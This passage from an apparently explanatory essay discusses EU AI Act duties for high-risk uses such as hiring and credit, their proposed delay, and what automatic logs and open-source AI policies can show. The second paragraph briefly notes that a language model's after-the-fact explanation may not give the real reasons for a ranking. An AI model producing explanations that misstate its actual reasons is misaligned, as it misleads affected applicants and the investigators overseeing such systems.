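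The European Union's AI Act covers many more uses. It classes AI used for tasks such as hiring and judging creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must make these systems log events automatically and give business customers enough information to interpret the results. People can also ask for an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. As passed in 2024, the law would have applied most of these duties from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The possible delay gave companies a reason to put off buying anything just to comply.

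These duties could produce different kinds of evidence. An automatic log might show that a system received an application at 10:14, used a certain version of the model and ranked the applicant fortieth. That would help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but the applicant still wouldn't know why they ranked so low. A language model could write a clear explanation afterwards, but the explanation might not give the real reasons for the ranking. A buyer who only needs to satisfy an inspector will choose the cheapest record that passes.

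Open-source projects' rules on AI use give a little evidence that requirements can do more than create paperwork. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects with explicit AI policies had more disclosure of AI use and fuller discussion during reviews. The policies may not be the cause, since projects that adopt them may already have more careful maintainers. Maintainers also read submissions and can reject them, as a judge can with a legal brief, whereas a hiring system's log may go unread unless a rejected applicant complains.
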